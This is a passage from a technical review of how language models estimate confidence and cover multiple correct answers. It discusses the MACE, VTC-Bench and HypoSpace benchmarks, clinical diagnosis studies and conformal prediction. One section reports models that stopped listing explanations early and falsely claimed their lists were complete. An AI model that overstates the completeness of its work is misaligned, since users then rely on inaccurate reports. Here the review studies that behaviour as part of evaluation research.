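To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with 1, 2, 4 or 6 correct answers. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each asks for one answer, and any correct answer counts. A typical question asks for a person who won a given award between two years, and widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the wording. They removed subjects with missing answers or filled in the answers, because an incomplete answer key would mark some correct answers wrong.

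Wang and colleagues tested 15 ways of estimating confidence. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as percentages averaged over the six domains. Semantic entropy measures how widely 20 samples spread over answer classes, and they convert it to a score that is higher when the samples agree.

| Measure | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
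| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Model's later check of its answer | 79.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

When a question has more correct answers, accuracy rises but agreement falls. Average agreement is about 3 points above accuracy with one correct answer and about 26 points below with six. A user who discarded answers with low agreement would therefore discard many correct ones. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true avoids most of the fall, because judging one answer doesn't require choosing among several.

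The model's stated confidence is far too high throughout, but its excess over accuracy shrinks from about 47 points to 31. On this measure, its average confidence is closer to its actual accuracy on questions with six correct answers. A fall in confidence is harmful only if confidence wasn't already too high.

Token probabilities fall as the number of correct answers grows, for much the same reason as agreement does. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ correct answers, each gets $1/N$, however well it has learned them. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the average first-token entropy rose from 1.22 with one correct answer to 1.68 with six, so the probability was already more spread out at the start of the answer.

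Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different comparison in *Why Don't You Know?*. They rewrote 539 questions so that each had one version with a single correct answer and another that asked for any one of several correct answers. They scored confidence measures by how much discarding the least certain answers improved the rest, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. Averaged over five models, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the single-answer versions to 0.429 on the multiple-answer versions. The score for stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262, though stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1.

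Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are more affected because they know more of the correct answers. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 5.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But size can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also fell by only 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Wang and colleagues count an answer as known if the model produces it with reasonable probability, so a model that knew six answers but always gave the same one would count as knowing one. A small fall in agreement could therefore come from limited knowledge or from mode collapse. MACE can't separate these explanations because it tested only finished assistants, with no base models for comparison.

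### Semantic Confidence Aggregation

Wang and colleagues propose correcting the effect by adding the probabilities of several answers instead of relying on one. Their method, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), samples 20 responses and groups them by meaning. It adds the probabilities the model assigned to the responses in each group, discards groups whose total is below a threshold, and adds the remaining totals. The threshold made almost no difference, so the simplest version adds the probabilities of all 20 responses.

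The table gives each score's AUROC for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where 50% is no better than chance.

| Score | Questions with 1 correct answer | Questions with 1, 2, 4 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SCA, no threshold | 80.5% | 76.7% |
| Agreement among samples | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| Probability of one response, adjusted for length | 80.9% | 73.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 78.9% | 72.5% |

SCA did best on the mixed questions, but it beat plain agreement by only 1.4 points. It also came first on most of the other models that Wang and colleagues tested. On Qwen2.5-32B, asking the model whether its answer was true and reading the probability of "True" scored 77.0%, against 73.8% for SCA. Plain agreement beat SCA by 78.0% to 75.6% on a sample of 500 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries.

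The gain may be small because SCA counts an answer each time it is sampled. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.9 and that answer appears in 18 of 20 samples. It contributes $18 \times 0.9 = 16.2$ to the score. If the model instead splits the 0.9 equally between two correct answers and each appears nine times, together they contribute $18 \times 0.45 = 8.1$. The score is halved although the model is just as likely to be right. Adding the probability of each distinct answer only once would give 0.9 in both cases. An earlier study cited by Goloburda and colleagues gives this approach some support. It found that the highest answer probability fell as the number of valid answers grew, but the total stayed stable.

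These totals also show that an SCA score isn't a probability, since it can be far above 1. Wang and colleagues evaluate the method by AUROC, which doesn't test calibration. A developer would have to fit a curve that maps scores to observed hit rates before using SCA as set-level confidence.

Even a perfect sum of answer probabilities would not show which answers are correct. A model might split its samples between acetaminophen and ibuprofen when asked for a headache drug, where both are right, or when asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, where only acetaminophen is. The sum is the same in both cases, so the user must know whether the question allows several correct answers in order to interpret it.

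### When collapse looks like knowledge

Agreement can also be too high. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where a model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On a set of science questions, large models made these consistent errors about as often as small ones, or slightly more often, though they made far fewer errors where the samples varied.

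Semantic entropy separated varied errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 82–92% across four models and two datasets, but only 36–54% for consistent errors. The low result is largely due to the design, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their perfect agreement. Other signals also became weaker on consistent errors, which is more informative. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 75–86% on them, and adding the activations of another language model that had read the same answer raised this to 81–93%.

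Another model can help detect consistent errors because models tend to make them on different questions. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. All the models in the study were finished assistants, and Tan and colleagues say the cause of these errors is still unknown. It could be misconceptions in the training data or a later stage of training.

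Ambiguous questions can produce the same false certainty. Goloburda and colleagues removed key details from their single-answer questions so that nobody could answer them without clarification. The models almost never asked for it. They usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, with lower uncertainty scores than for ordinary wrong answers.

The table puts the two errors side by side, with 20 samples in each case.

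| What the model does | Agreement | Share of samples that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the only correct answer 18 times | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gives one correct answer 12 times and another 6 times | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gives the same wrong answer 20 times | 1.00 | 0 |

When confidence is measured by agreement between samples, a collapsed model can appear better calibrated than a varied one on questions with several correct answers. Suppose a question has six correct answers and a model gives all six equally often. Every sample is correct, but each answer makes up only 0.17 of the samples in the long run, so the model seems very uncertain. Twenty samples would contain 97% of the correct answers on average. If preference tuning then made the model repeat just one of the six, agreement and accuracy would both be 1.00. Its calibration would look perfect, even though set recall had fallen to 1/6.

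## Tests that score several answers together: diagnoses and hypotheses

To measure set recall, an evaluator must recognize the correct answers that a model left out. Some benchmarks use a fixed list of correct answers, and others use a program that checks any answer a model proposes. The tests below measure how many valid answers finished models miss. They include no base models, so they can't establish whether preference tuning, RLVR or another training stage caused the gaps.

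### Counting distinct valid results

Le Bronnec and Yokota's benchmark, VTC-Bench, gives a model several attempts at the same problem and scores the attempts together. For each attempt $i$, a program checks the output and collects the valid results in a set $R_i$. After $k$ attempts, the score, *validated task coverage* (VTC), is

$$\mathrm{VTC} = u(R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_k)$$

The union merges repeats, and the function $u$ turns the merged set into a count or into a share of a known target. Suppose a reference list contains diagnoses A, B, C and D. One attempt names A and B, and the next names A, C and a disease that isn't on the list. The merged set includes three of the four listed diagnoses, so the score is 3/4.

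The benchmark has five tasks, and programs do all the scoring.

| Task | Problems | One attempt | What counts as one result | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | 164 | A molecule with requested properties | Core ring structure | 20 |
| Software repair | 230 | A patch for a security flaw | Set of functions the patch changes | 10 |
| Bug finding | 188 | Up to five test inputs | Group of faulty programs that fail the same tests | 5 |
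| Diagnosis | 302 | Up to seven diagnoses | Medical concept code | 5 |
| Evidence search | 739 | Up to five passages | Part of the question that a passage supports | 10 |

For molecules and patches, the score is the number of distinct results. For the other tasks, it is set recall, which in evidence search gives more weight to the more important parts of a question.

Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four models (two versions of Qwen3.6, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) at three temperatures, with and without reasoning before the answer. In four of the five tasks, all but bug finding, the configuration that did best on a single attempt was not the best of the 24 after all the attempts. In software repair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led on one attempt, but after ten attempts GLM-4.7 had found 0.5 more distinct repairs per problem. In evidence search, GLM-4.7 led both times, but at a temperature of 0.6 for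 one attempt and 1.2 for ten.

Model rankings can change with the number of attempts because a model that repeats itself gains little from further attempts. Take a question with four correct answers. A model that always gives the same two finds half of them, however often the user asks. Another model gives one of the four at random each time, so it finds a quarter of them on the first attempt but 76% on average after five.

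### The diagnosis task

The diagnosis task uses the 302 published hospital cases on which McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE. The model reads the patient's history and writes up to seven ranked diagnoses. It then looks up its diagnoses in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), the medical vocabulary that the benchmark uses to merge synonyms, and chooses their codes. A program compares these codes with a reference list made from the published differential and the final diagnosis. The reference lists contain 2 to 19 codes, with a median of 8.

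Averaged over the 24 configurations, set recall was about 20% after one attempt and 33% after five. The best configuration reached 36%, or roughly three codes out of eight. After one attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning led Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning by 1.7 percentage points, but after five it was 2.2 points behind. Both margins are small, but they persisted when the researchers repeatedly resampled the cases.

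These recall figures probably understate how many of the reference diagnoses the models named. Codes must match exactly, so a model that gives a broader or narrower name for the right disease may receive no credit. A model that names the right disease but chooses the wrong code also loses the credit. In the reference, 148 of the 2,190 published diagnoses have more than one code, and a model that finds only one of those codes recovers only part of the diagnosis.

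### How well simpler measures predict coverage

Developers usually choose models by the quality of single answers. To test this habit, Le Bronnec and Yokota selected the five configurations with the best single-attempt quality in each task and measured how far their coverage fell short of the best available. They did the same for surface variety, which for most tasks is the number of differently written valid outputs. The table also shows how many selected configurations were among the top five for coverage, where random selection would give about one.

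| Task | Selected by quality: shortfall | In top five | Selected by surface variety: shortfall | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | 7.1% | 4 | 7.1% | 4 |
| Software repair | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% | 0 |
| Bug finding | 12.3% | 2 | 3.2% | 3 |
| Diagnosis | 13.8% | 0 | 3.5% | 4 |
| Evidence search | 2.2% | 4 | 16.2% | 0 |

Neither measure is reliable across tasks. For diagnosis, quality is the share of codes from a single attempt that are in the reference list. GLM-4.7 with reasoning had the highest quality, 27%, but the second-lowest set recall after five attempts. Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning, at the highest temperature, had the lowest quality, 18.5%, but the second-highest set recall.

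Surface variety predicted coverage well for diagnosis, but the measure counts different wordings only if their codes match the reference, so it already includes a check for correctness. A count of all the different phrases a model writes might predict coverage much less well.

### Temperature, reasoning and earlier answers

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons. In 25 of those, single-attempt quality fell, so a developer who looked only at single answers would have rejected a change that improved the set. For diagnosis, the higher temperature added about 3 points of set recall when the models answered directly, but less than 1 point when they reasoned first.

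Reasoning also affected single answers and sets differently. It improved single-attempt quality in 44 of 60 comparisons but coverage in only 36. The conflict was sharper in diagnosis, where reasoning raised precision in all 12 comparisons but lowered set recall after five attempts in nine of them. The same trained model ran with and without reasoning, so the effect comes from how the model answers, not from an extra training stage.

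One way to avoid repeats is to show the model its earlier attempts and ask for something different. Le Bronnec and Yokota compared such chains of attempts with independent ones in eight configurations.

| Task | Average change in coverage | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | +16.0% | 6 of 8 |
| Evidence search | +8.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Bug finding | +0.7% | 4 of 8 |
| Diagnosis | −7.9% | 1 of 8 |
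| Software repair | −11.5% | 0 of 8 |

For diagnosis, chaining reduced average precision from 22% to 12%. Asking for a substantively different list pushes the model away from plausible diagnoses it has already named, and the replacements were often not in the reference. That alone doesn't explain why recall also fell, which may be partly due to the coding step. Five independent attempts at the same disease give the model five chances to choose the matching code, but a chain that avoids repeats may give it only one. If so, some of the loss comes from the scoring, and a clinician reading the chained lists might not notice it.

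### Problems whose explanations can all be listed

A fixed list of diagnoses depends on what one physician wrote down. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial puzzles small enough for a program to list every explanation that fits the data. Sinha and colleagues used this benchmark to test inverse probability scaling.

In one of its three tasks, the model gets a top view of stacked blocks and proposes a structure that could produce that view. Blocks can't float, so if the view shows three occupied squares and each stack can be up to three blocks high, there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible structures. With stacks of up to five blocks, there are 125. In the other two tasks, the model proposes causal graphs that fit the results of changing one variable at a time, and logical formulas that relate the traits of two parents to those of their offspring.

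Chen and colleagues usually collect as many proposals as there are valid explanations, and report three measures. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit the data. *Uniqueness* is the share of proposals, valid or not, that don't repeat an earlier one. *Recovery*, or set recall, is the share of all valid explanations that the model found. Suppose a model makes 27 proposals for the block puzzle, of which 3 are invalid and 6 repeat earlier valid ones. Validity is 24/27, uniqueness is 21/27 and recovery is 18/27.

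The table shows recovery for the three strongest of the seven models they tested.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 27 explanations | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Blocks, 125 explanations | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Causal graphs, 6 variables | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Causal graphs, 160 explanations | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Logical formulas, easiest setting | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
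| Logical formulas, hardest setting | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

In the two larger settings for blocks and graphs, every proposal was valid, so the whole shortfall came from repeats. On the hardest formulas, only 41% to 65% of these models' proposals were valid, so errors caused many of the missing explanations. Older models also failed on smaller problems. On the six-variable graphs, 73% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, yet it recovered only 7% of the explanations. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may handle larger problems before their recovery falls.

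Chen and colleagues describe the proposals as independent samples, but their method also shows the model its earlier proposals. Recovery close to 100% is only plausible if the model uses them. A model that drew independently and gave all 160 graphs equal probability would recover about 63% of them in 160 draws, because some draws would be repeats. The drop on larger problems therefore shows that this strategy starts to fail as the list of earlier proposals grows, but it doesn't directly measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

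### A bound on coverage

For samples that really are independent, Chen and colleagues derive a limit on coverage. Suppose a small group of $K$ valid explanations has total probability $\alpha$, and the remaining valid explanations share $1-\alpha$. In $N$ draws, a model can find at most all $K$ of the favoured explanations, plus one new explanation for each draw that falls outside the group. The expected number of distinct explanations, $C_N$, therefore satisfies

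$$\mathbb{E}[C_N] \le K + N(1-\alpha)$$

If 10 of 160 explanations have 99% of the probability, 160 draws will produce at most 11.6 distinct explanations on average, or 7% of the total. Even 1,600 draws will produce at most 26 on average. This can happen when every sample is valid.

The paper links concentrated probabilities to training on likelihood and preferences, but the bound holds for any concentrated distribution, whatever produced it. The experiments don't include base models, so they can't test that link.

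More samples didn't reliably help in practice either. On the hardest formulas, tripling the number of proposals changed recovery by −1.4 points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Temperature also had no consistent effect, unlike in VTC-Bench. The two benchmarks differ in task and in whether the model sees its earlier answers. The HypoSpace results also varied so much between problems that they could hide a small benefit.

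### Asking for explanations of each size

The models were strongly biased toward simple formulas. In the hardest setting, between 96% and 100% of the valid formulas they wrote had three operators or fewer, although many valid formulas had four or five. Chen and colleagues therefore tried *stratified decoding*, which prompts a model separately for formulas with no operators, one operator, two operators and so on. Before this change, no model had found any of the complex formulas.

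| Model | Recovery before | Recovery after | Complex formulas found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 30.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.2% | 28.2% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 33.3% | 37.2% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17.9% | 25.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 14.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

Recovery rose for four models and fell for three, including the two that had started highest. The percentages are all consistent with a single problem that has 78 valid formulas, 29 of them complex. If they come from such a problem, 3.4% is one complex formula and Grok 4's 17.2% is five.

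The method also used information from the answer key. It divided the requests among the sizes in proportion to the number of valid formulas of each size. A real user wouldn't know those numbers and would have to guess how many explanations of each size to request.

Models can also stop too early when they choose how many explanations to give. On a problem with 40 valid formulas, GPT-4o gave 9 and claimed to have covered the possibilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 23 and Grok 4 at 22, both on the grounds that their lists were sufficient. Users can't rely on such claims to tell whether a list is complete.

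Chen and colleagues also report the same collapse on one problem based on real yeast genetics, but the results were more mixed. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every explanation, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 86%, and the other three models gave no valid explanation, which is a failure of accuracy, not diversity.

### Ranked diagnoses in clinical studies

Clinical researchers usually measure the hit rate against the confirmed diagnosis. In McDuff and colleagues' study, 20 internal medicine physicians wrote lists of diagnoses for the 302 cases, first without help and then with it. For each case, one physician used search engines and other standard resources, and another could also use AMIE. The physicians' lists had three to ten diagnoses, while AMIE on its own always gave ten.

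| Source of the list | Average length | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 6.4 | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 6.9 | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 7.6 | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 10 | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE's longer lists don't explain its lead. When the researchers cut each of its lists to the length the physician had chosen for that case, its hit rate was still about 59%. The last few entries therefore added almost no hits, although they may still have been diseases worth ruling out.

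The physicians who used AMIE did better than those who used search, but worse than AMIE alone. When using AMIE, they added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11. In interviews, they described holding on to their first ideas and wanting the model to indicate when it was unsure.

Which model scored higher again depended on how many of the listed diagnoses counted. On 70 of the cases, GPT-4 placed the correct diagnosis first slightly more often than AMIE, a difference small enough to be chance. AMIE had the higher hit rate when two or more diagnoses counted. The prompt may partly explain this, since it asked AMIE for a "diverse and thorough" differential with many unique possibilities.

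Newer models do better on such cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on 143 cases from the same journal series. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and placed it first in 52%. AMIE received a different set of cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

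Published cases are diagnostic puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to solve them. Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 emergency patients to compare a later version of the model, o1, with two experienced physicians. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, o1's list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. At admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

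A better hit rate doesn't guarantee that a list covers the dangerous alternatives. In 18 training cases, the researchers checked lists for diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model's lists included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, not significantly more than the lists from GPT-4 or the physicians.

The results of these studies also depend on how strictly evaluators match diagnoses. o1-preview's score rises from 78.3% to 97.9% if very close or merely helpful diagnoses also count. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* gives five points for a correct diagnosis in the first five places, four points for the next five, and so on, so first and fifth place score the same. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients, scored 159 scenarios twice, once against the true diagnosis and once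 against any disease on an accepted differential. AMIE did better than primary care physicians on both. The second score is still a hit rate, so it doesn't measure how much of the accepted differential AMIE listed (set recall).

### Stated probabilities and real outcomes

The hit rates above don't show whether a model can accurately estimate how likely its diagnoses are. To study that, Brodeur and colleagues used five primary care cases that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already answered. The model and the clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. An expert panel had set the reference probabilities from published research.

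Overall, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, but it was clearly better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at estimating the probability of reduced blood supply to the heart after a test. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. Such variation is a problem for patients, but close agreement among a model's estimates isn't evidence that they are accurate. The comparison also used only five cases, which is too few to measure calibration.

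Comparing predictions with what happened to patients is a stronger test. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* did this for a complication in which the brain loses blood supply after a blood vessel bursts. A language model estimated the probability of the complication at three stages of care, with Brier scores of 0.187, 0.189 and 0.183 (lower is better). The study's other figures imply that about 30% of patients had the complication, so giving every patient a probability of 0.30 would have scored 0.21. The model's scores were only about a tenth better than that.

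Their calibration was reasonable. The study fitted a curve from the stated probabilities to the outcomes, where a slope of 1 is ideal and a lower slope means the probabilities are too extreme. The slopes were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.97, all statistically compatible with 1. By the last stage, however, the model overestimated the risk on average. These are predictions of a single event, so they don't test confidence in a set of competing diagnoses.

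A model that is well calibrated on one medical task may not be on another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on examination questions and 52 diagnostic cases, and found that calibration differed between the two. Smaller generative models that can run on local computers stated probabilities that separated their right and wrong answers poorly. GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did much better. It stated a probability of at least 0.90 for 44% of the diagnostic cases, or about 23, and was correct on all of them. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

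The same study included cases where the correct diagnosis was missing from the options. In six of the nine test conditions, a rule that accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 would still have accepted a wrong diagnosis. When probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed options, a model cannot assign any probability to the correct answer being missing unless the list includes "none of the above".

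*Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for clinics with few resources. The system's probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.275, and the errors were worst for the most dangerous conditions. The interface therefore emphasizes the order and severity of the diagnoses and shows bars instead of a prominent percentage. This protects clinicians from misleading figures but leaves them without a confidence level for the set as a whole.

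### When the reference list is incomplete

A reference differential records what one expert thought worth mentioning, so a model's reasonable diagnosis counts as an error if the expert omitted it. The reference lists in VTC-Bench come from published differentials that average about 7 diagnoses per case. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 16.8 per case in the expert discussions of 75 cases from the same hospital's series. The cases and counting rules differ, but the gap suggests that a reference list depends heavily on who compiles it.

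Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge that their lists may omit plausible diagnoses, but keep them fixed to score every model against the same diagnoses. This makes the comparison consistent but not necessarily fair, because omissions can hurt a diverse model more than a narrow one, for example when a case has ten reasonable diagnoses and the reference contains only the six most familiar.

| Model's list | Set recall, reference list | Set precision, reference list | Set recall, all ten |
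|---|---|---|---|
| Five familiar diagnoses | 5/6 | 5/5 | 5/10 |
| Four familiar and four less familiar | 4/6 | 4/8 | 8/10 |

The broader list covers more of the reasonable diagnoses but scores worse on both measures that the evaluator can calculate. If preference tuning makes models favour familiar answers, as the theory of typicality bias predicts, an incomplete reference could hide part of the resulting loss of coverage.

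Incomplete references also distort calibration. A model that correctly gives a diagnosis a 90% chance of being reasonable gets a squared error of 0.81 if the reference omits that diagnosis, the same error it would get for giving 90% to an absurd one.

Tasks with a program that checks every proposal, such as molecule design and HypoSpace, don't have this problem. For diagnosis, the alternative is human judgment. McDuff and colleagues asked specialists to write their own differentials and then rate how complete the other lists were. For 55% of the cases, the specialist judged that AMIE's list contained all the reasonable candidates. On the same cases, the best configuration in VTC-Bench recovered 36% of the reference codes in five attempts. The results come from different models and can't be compared directly, but much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since a specialist can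 accept a near match or ignore an unimportant omission. However, only one specialist rated each case, and another might have expected different diseases.

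## Statistical guarantees that a set contains a correct answer

In the benchmarks and clinical studies above, the prompt or the model determined the length of each list, and researchers then measured the hit rate. Conformal prediction starts from a target hit rate, such as 90%, and lets the number of answers vary from question to question. It works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

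### Choosing a threshold for multiple-choice questions

*Split conformal prediction*, the simplest version, needs a collection of held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in training. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, applied it to exam questions with four options. They took the model's probability for each option letter and scored each held-out question by

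$$s = 1 - p(\text{correct option})$$

A high score means that the model gave the correct answer a low probability. With $n$ held-out questions and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score, one minus its probability, is at most the threshold.

Suppose 99 held-out patients have the same findings as the patient with four possible diagnoses, and 50 of them turn out to have A, 30 have B, 14 have C and 5 have D. A model with the true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 gives these four groups scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. For a hit rate of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, which belongs to a patient with C and equals 0.85. The set for the next such patient therefore contains A, B and C, the diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.15. Its hit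 rate is 95%, which exceeds the 90% target because dropping C would reduce the rate to 80%.

The sharpened model from the earlier example gives C a probability of only 0.02. The 90th smallest score still belongs to a patient with C, so the rule sets a higher threshold and again keeps A, B and C. The model's probabilities for this set add up to about 0.05 more than its hit rate, but the conformal rule doesn't use that total. Overconfidence is harmless here because the model still gives every option a probability and ranks the options correctly.

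### What the guarantee assumes

If $C(X)$ is the set for a new question $X$ with correct answer $Y$, split conformal prediction guarantees that

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the held-out questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Random draws from one pool of questions satisfy it. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all the scores. With 99 held-out questions, that score has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores, in which case the set contains the correct answer. Ties can only raise this chance.

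This argument holds regardless of the model's quality. A model that assigned probabilities at random would also reach a hit rate of 90%, but only by keeping about 90% of the options.

Exchangeability fails when the new questions differ from the held-out ones. Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, a base model, on 16 exam subjects. When the held-out and new questions came from the same subject, the hit rate was close to the 90% target. When the threshold was set on high-school computer science and applied to business ethics, the hit rate was about 83%. The shortfall was smaller when the two subjects were similar, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. A hospital would face the same problem if it set its threshold on published diagnostic puzzles and then applied it to its ordinary patients.

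Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed rate is only an average. If easy and hard questions are equally common, sets that contain the right answer for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones contain it 90% of the time overall. A user with a hard question is therefore less likely to get a set containing the right answer than the guarantee suggests.

### Valid sets that exclude very little

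A valid set can give its user little information, as a medical study shows. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two finished assistants with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, on a dataset of 2,816 English exam questions and another of 4,927 Arabic ones. Each model answered both datasets at three target hit rates, with and without a temperature correction to its probabilities. In all 24 settings, the hit rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the questions, was within 0.006 of the target.

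The table gives the results for a target of 90%, with the correction. The last column follows from the study's averages, because a set with every option always contains the correct answer.

| Model and questions | Accuracy of top answer | Average share of options kept | Sets with one option | Sets with every option | Hit rate of sets that exclude an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% | 87% |
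| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% | 70% |

For Jais on the Arabic questions, two thirds of the sets included every option. These sets were certain to contain the correct answer, so only 70% of the others had to contain it for the overall rate to reach 90%. The guarantee held, but the sets were little better than a random selection of options.

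One-option sets, which look like the model's most reliable answers, also fell short of 90%. Qwen's were correct 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, or 84% and 71% without the temperature correction. Hit rates also differed by subject, from 81% to 96% in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic, although some subjects had few questions. They also depend on which questions are held out. When Mariya repeatedly resampled the questions and drew a single split each time, 95% of Qwen's hit rates in English fell between 86% and 93.5%.

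The temperature correction removed 82–93% of the expected calibration error but did not make the sets more useful. Qwen's English sets contained 2.51 of the four options on average both before and after it. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks the options, and a model that ranks the right answer low needs large sets to include it. Lowering the coverage target was more effective. Qwen's English sets shrank to 1.85 options at an 80% target and grew to 2.96 at 95%.

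These results don't establish an effect of language, because the two datasets differ in subjects, level and number of options. They also don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The base model that Kumar and colleagues tested had an ECE of 1–7%, depending on the subject, and its one-option sets were correct about 90% of the time for most subjects. Mariya's assistants had an uncorrected ECE of 24–49%. Overconfidence after tuning could explain part of this gap, but the models and questions differ, and Mariya ran the assistants at reduced numerical precision.

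### Sampling until the set is large enough

A question with a free-text answer has no fixed list of options to score. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore calibrate the way a set grows:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The procedure discards the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set, or if its estimated quality is too low. The quality estimate is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
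3. Otherwise, the answer joins the set. The procedure stops if a score for the whole set is high enough, and draws again if not, up to a fixed number of samples.

This requires three thresholds, for similarity, quality and stopping. The developer tries many combinations on held-out questions and tests whether each combination's true error rate could be above the target. Suppose the target is 20%, and one combination misses on 12 of 100 questions, meaning that those 12 sets contain no correct answer. If its true error rate were 20%, the chance of 12 or fewer misses would be 2.5%, so this result is good evidence that the combination meets the target. With 18 misses, the corresponding chance would be 36%, and the combination would fail the test. Testing more combinations makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the method also corrects for the number of tests. The developer then selects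 a passing combination that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

The resulting guarantee has two probabilities:

$$P\big(\text{hit rate on new questions} \ge 1 - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error target, and $\delta$ is the risk that an unlucky choice of held-out questions leads to thresholds that miss it. Quach and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.05. Ordinary conformal prediction averages over the choice of held-out questions and does not separately limit the risk of an unlucky one. Both guarantees average over new questions.

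Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples. The average error rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, a stopping score based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half as large as a score that only counted samples, on average over the range of targets. One of the successful scores adds up the estimated quality of the answers in the set. This sum doesn't have to be a calibrated confidence that the set contains a correct answer, because the method only compares it with a threshold.

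None of the models had been preference-tuned. The trivia model was the base model LLaMA-13B, and the other two were models fine-tuned for their tasks.

A set of long reports can contain an acceptable one without identifying it. The paper therefore adds a second rule that selects individual sentences, such as "The heart is mildly enlarged", and limits how often a selection includes any incorrect sentence.

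### The lowest error rate that sampling can reach

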